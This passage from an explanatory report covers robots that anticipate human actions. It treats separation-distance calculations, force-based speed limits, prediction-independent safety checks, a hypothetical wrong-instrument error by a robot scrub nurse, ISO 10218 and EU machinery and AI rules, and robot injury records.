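| The leg presses the hand against the table | A limit on force, and an arm the worker can push away |

Only the check in the first row depends on how accurate the predictions are. The others work just as well when the predictions are badly wrong, so a cell needs at least one of these others.

The case in the last row is the most dangerous. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) explains that the current standard for industrial robots separates *transient* contact, in which the body part can recoil, from *quasi-static* contact, in which the robot clamps it against something. Some contact is quite likely when a robot works close to people's hands. Xu and colleagues' faster robot bumped participants about once for every two radios assembled.

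### How far away the robot has to stop

*Separation monitoring* means slowing or stopping a robot when a person comes within a set distance. The distance has to cover everything that can happen before the robot is at rest:

S = v_h (T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + C + Z

Here v_h is the person's speed towards the robot and v_r the robot's speed towards the person. T_r is the time the system takes to react and T_s the time the robot then takes to stop. B is the distance the robot travels while braking, C allows for how far a hand can reach past the sensor before the sensor detects it, and Z covers errors in the measured positions. If nothing measures the person's speed, the system must assume 1.6 m/s, a walking pace, according to *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021).

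Take a robot that moves at 0.5 m/s, reacts in 0.1 seconds and stops in another 0.3:

- The person covers 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m.
- The robot covers 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 m before it starts braking.
- It covers about 0.08 m while braking.

The total distance is 0.77 m, before any margin for reach or sensor error. The person's movement accounts for more than four-fifths of it, so stopping the robot faster is the most effective way to shorten it. Halving the braking time to 0.15 seconds would reduce the distance to 0.49 m.

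Published distances vary for the same reason. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) gives about 0.8 m for a small arm that moves at 0.5 m/s and stops in 0.4 seconds. In *Safe physical HRI* (2019), with a stopping time of 0.43 seconds, the person's movement alone accounts for 0.85 m. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* gives only 0.236 m for a larger arm moving at 5 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.004 seconds and a stop in 0.1 seconds and 5 cm. That looks too optimistic, because an arm that brakes evenly from 5 m/s in 0.1 seconds travels 25 cm, which would raise the distance to 0.44 m.

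The formula does not include the person's next action. If the program guesses wrong and the worker comes closer than 0.77 m, the robot stops, which delays the work by a few seconds.

A wrong prediction can lead to a collision if someone has used it to shorten the separation distance. Suppose an engineer assumes that a person who is about to tighten a leg won't move faster than 0.5 m/s. The formula then gives 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.05 + 0.08 = 0.33 m, so the robot can work much closer. If the worker lunges for the screw at 1.6 m/s, the gap shrinks by 0.21 m before the brakes engage. The hand hits the arm about 0.06 seconds later, while the arm is still moving at 0.4 m/s.

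### Contact that doesn't injure

A robot can also slow down as the person approaches instead of stopping at a fixed distance. With the same reaction time and brakes, the robot in the example could move at 0.3 m/s when the person is 0.5 m away. The allowed speed falls to zero close to the person, so a robot under separation monitoring alone can hand over a table leg only by staying still while the person takes it.

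The alternative is to limit how hard the robot can hit. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) describes how a limit on contact force becomes a limit on speed. It treats the body part as a spring. If the greatest permitted force is F, the stiffness is k, and the moving masses of the robot and the body part are m_r and m_h, the top speed is

v = F / √(k m), where 1/m = 1/m_r + 1/m_h.

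With invented figures of 150 N for the force limit, 75,000 N/m for stiffness, 5 kg for the arm and 0.6 kg for the hand, the speed limit is 0.75 m/s. If the table top is behind the hand, the hand can't recoil, so the calculation uses the arm's full 5 kg and the limit drops to 0.24 m/s. The robot should therefore slow down most where it could trap someone, whatever it predicts the person will do. The calculation assumes a blunt surface. A hex key or a blade concentrates the same force on a smaller area, so a safe arm can become unsafe when it picks up a tool.

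### Using predictions without losing the guarantee

A prediction can safely influence what the robot tries to do, as long as a separate check that ignores the prediction decides whether the robot may move.

One such check covers every movement the person could make. Before each short movement, the program calculates everywhere each part of the person's body could reach before the robot has finished moving and stopped. If the robot's path and stopping manoeuvre stay clear of those places, the robot goes ahead. Otherwise it carries out the stop it has already checked. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) reports that such methods let a robot keep working with a person about 0.2 m away, as long as sensors measure the person's position continuously. At 1.6 m/s, a person covers 0.2 m in an eighth of a second, so the robot must be light or slow enough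 to stop within that time. The check no longer guarantees safety if the camera loses track of the person's hand or if someone moves faster than the assumed maximum speed.

Workers' habits can also help an engineer choose between settings that are all safe. In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026) used a camera to record where people stood in two working factory cells over several shifts. A large protective zone lets the robot move fast but stops it whenever someone walks past. A smaller zone causes fewer stops, but the robot must move more slowly or brake harder. Their program replays the recorded movements against each possible zone and counts the stops that zone would have caused.

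Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot moves for 1,200 seconds in each hour and loses 10 seconds per stop. A large zone causes 20 stops an hour, which waste 200 seconds. A smaller zone causes 4 stops, which waste 40 seconds, but it also cuts the robot's speed by a tenth, which adds about 133 seconds. The smaller zone is better here because it wastes about 173 seconds in total. On a quieter floor, where the large zone caused only 6 stops an hour, the large zone would be better because it would waste only 60 seconds.

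In one cell the program proposed reducing the distance from 1.744 m to 1.435 m, and productivity rose by an average of 9% across the two cells. Bajrami and colleagues had no comparison cells and couldn't publish all their data, so other changes may explain part of the gain. A safety engineer reviews each proposal, and the formula still assumes people walk at 1.6 m/s. A camera error can therefore lead to a poor proposal but can't make the cell less safe. The companies insisted on this before allowing the installation.

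Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, predict the person's movement over the fraction of a second the robot needs to stop. Ordinary monitoring assumes the person moves at a constant speed, but their controller also uses the person's acceleration. On a real arm, one of their two versions strayed 63% less from its planned path than the other. A person who approaches at 1.6 m/s while slowing by 4 m/s every second covers 0.32 m in 0.4 seconds, half the distance they would cover at constant speed. The robot has that extra space only if the person keeps slowing down. Accounting for acceleration improves safety when the person speeds up.

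Yusuf and colleagues propose that the robot choose between three circles around the person. The smallest covers the space the person needs for the task, the next covers the reach of fully stretched arms, and the largest covers the space the person could fall into. The largest leaves the robot little room, but choosing a smaller one means assuming that the person won't stretch or fall beyond it. They tested the idea only in simulation.

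### Growing more cautious

A robot can also detect when its model of the person has stopped working. It considers two explanations, that the person is behaving as the model predicts or that they might do anything, and updates its belief in each by Bayes' rule. Suppose its belief in the model starts at 0.95, and the worker then makes three movements in a row that each had a probability of 0.05 under the model. The second explanation spreads its probability evenly over five possible movements, so each had a probability of 0.2. The robot's belief in the model falls to 0.83, then 0.54, then 0.23. As it falls, the space the robot treats as possibly occupied expands towards everywhere the person could reach.

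This makes repeated surprises safer, but the first one can still cause a collision. At 30 updates per second, three updates take 0.1 seconds, and a person can move 16 cm in that time. In Naik and colleagues' simulation of two arms at one table, detecting a change of behaviour roughly halved the number of close approaches but left about one per episode.

The risk of contact also adds up across movements, even when its probability is limited for each one. A robot that accepts a 1% chance of contact on each of 15 movements has a 14% chance of at least one contact per assembly, if the chances are independent. Growing caution is useful for choosing smoother paths that need fewer stops, provided a guaranteed stop backs it up.

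### The wrong instrument in an eye operation

In an assembly cell, a wrong part usually wastes time, although a screw that is too long can come through the table top. An instrument can do more harm. Imagine a robot scrub nurse during cataract surgery, near the end of the ultrasound stage:

1. The back of the lens capsule tears. The surgeon sees it, but the program, trained mostly on operations without complications, doesn't detect it.
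2. The program predicts the usual next tool, the irrigation/aspiration handpiece, and the robot picks it up.
3. The surgeon now needs the cannula with protective gel, to hold the eye's front chamber open, and perhaps afterwards the vitrectomy handpiece.
4. The surgeon holds out a hand without looking up from the microscope, and the robot delivers the irrigation/aspiration handpiece.
5. If the surgeon notices, the eye goes without the gel while the robot changes tools. If not, suction near the tear can pull forward the gel that fills the back of the eye.

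Each step allows a check. A program that recognises the tear could stop predicting and leave the choice to the surgeon. One that doesn't may still detect an unusually long stage or a movement it can't classify, and ask. The robot could say the instrument's name and release it only after the surgeon confirms, which takes a second or two. It could also leave the predicted instrument on the tray until someone asks for it. A human nurse watching the tray can catch the error, though less reliably if the robot is nearly always right and the nurse has stopped checking.

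Roughly a quarter of the Munich system's predictions are wrong, so if a robot released instruments without confirmation, the surgeon would have to catch several errors per operation. Most would be obvious, since a surgeon can feel the difference between scissors and a clipper. Two thin cannulas are much easier to confuse, and they may hold different fluids.

A robot can also offer the right instrument at the wrong moment. If it offers the lens injector before the surgeon has cleared the soft lens material, its arm gets in the way of someone working through an opening about 3 mm wide, where a nudge of a few millimetres is as large as the opening. Separation monitoring doesn't fit this setting well because the surgeon's hands and the robot have to work close together throughout. Stopping isn't always safe either. A robot that freezes while holding an instrument the surgeon needs can cause harm,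 so the staff must be able to take the instrument out of its grip.

### Standards and law

The main standard for factory robots is ISO 10218, which ISO (2025) revised in February 2025. Part 1 covers the robot and Part 2 covers the workplace around it. The revision includes most of ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for people and robots working together. Hartmann and colleagues explain that the formula for the separation distance is now binding. The force and pressure limits for 29 body regions are formally only guidance, but the main text refers to them, and companies that rely on force limits must measure contact forces and pressures.

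The 2025 edition also divides robots into two classes. An arm with a mass of up to 10 kg, a force of up to 50 N and a speed of up to 250 mm/s belongs to Class I, and anything above that belongs to Class II. The class determines how reliable a robot's safety functions must be, but does not limit its mass, force or speed. Class II safety functions must have fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours. No predictor in the furniture or surgery tests comes close to that reliability, which is a good reason to keep predictions out of the safety functions.

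ISO no longer uses the term "collaborative robot" because the same arm can be safe in one application and dangerous in another. Its safety standard requires integrators to plan for reasonably foreseeable misuse, which would probably include a worker reaching across the table for a dropped screw. But the standard applies only to industrial workplaces with adult workers and excludes medical uses and consumer products, so it doesn't cover a robot scrub nurse or a robot that helps someone build a table at home.

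The EU's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces a directive from 2006. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work. A European Parliament summary lists six categories of product that an outside body must assess, including safety components that use machine learning and change their own behaviour. A program that only decides which table leg to fetch is probably not a safety component, but one that shortens the separation distance probably is, and it would need the outside assessment if it keeps learning on the job.

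In July 2026 the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also changed how the AI Act applies to machines, amending both that Act and the Machinery Regulation. Requirements for high-risk AI in machinery will now appear only in the Machinery Regulation, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* by KAN, the German commission that represents worker safety in standards work. Manufacturers should therefore not need a second assessment, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* points out.

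The European Commission has until August 2028 to write those requirements. Ståhl and Romani (2026) object in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* that workers will have weaker protection until then, since technical standards can't create protections that the law doesn't guarantee. They describe a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague and leaves no record of why. If a robot acted on a wrong prediction, the reason would also go unrecorded unless the robot stored the prediction.

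Medical devices didn't get this exemption. DIGITALEUROPE, an industry group, complains in *AI omnibus* (2026) that device makers must still satisfy both the Medical Device Regulation and the AI Act. The AI Act's duties for AI built into products start on 2 August 2028. Kernbach, Brat and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid robots in the operating room*, write that whether a robot is classified as high-risk depends on what it does, not on its shape. A robot that cleans the room would generally not be high-risk, but one that handles sterile instruments would be, and would need formal risk management, documentation and human oversight.

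Kernbach and colleagues propose that surgical robots pass laboratory tests, simulations and trials in an operating room without patients, and then start with cleaning and room preparation. The robots would take on a scrub nurse's work only after meeting safety thresholds in those first tasks. For early systems, the researchers favour supervised autonomy, in which an identifiable person remains responsible. They add that current rules leave gaps in liability for fully autonomous robots.

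### Injury records

Larry Layne of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health searched a national census of fatal work injuries and found 41 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2017. In 78% of them, a robot struck the person, and many of these people were maintaining the robot. Almost all of the deaths predate the close collaboration described here, and the count can't be turned into a rate without knowing how many hours people spent near robots. But the maintenance deaths suggest a weakness in robots that anticipate people's actions. Someone repairing a robot isn't following any of the steps in its task model, so its predictions about them are useless.

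Kernbach and colleagues trace many adverse events in surgery to how teams manage the operating room, citing missing or faulty equipment, poor communication, staff shortages, unfamiliar teams and interruptions. They report that nearly half of the complications are preventable. A helper that has the right tool ready might prevent some of these. But the figure doesn't separate wrong instruments from the other causes, so we can't tell from it how many injuries better anticipation would avoid or how many a wrong guess would add.

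Small trials can't establish the injury rate either. If a robot nurse got through 24 operations without injuring anyone, the true rate could still be as high as about 12%. Researchers would need records from thousands of operations or assemblies, including the program's prediction and confidence level, the robot's action and the person's next action. They would also need to log near misses, because injury figures don't include cases where a surgeon hands back the wrong instrument in time.
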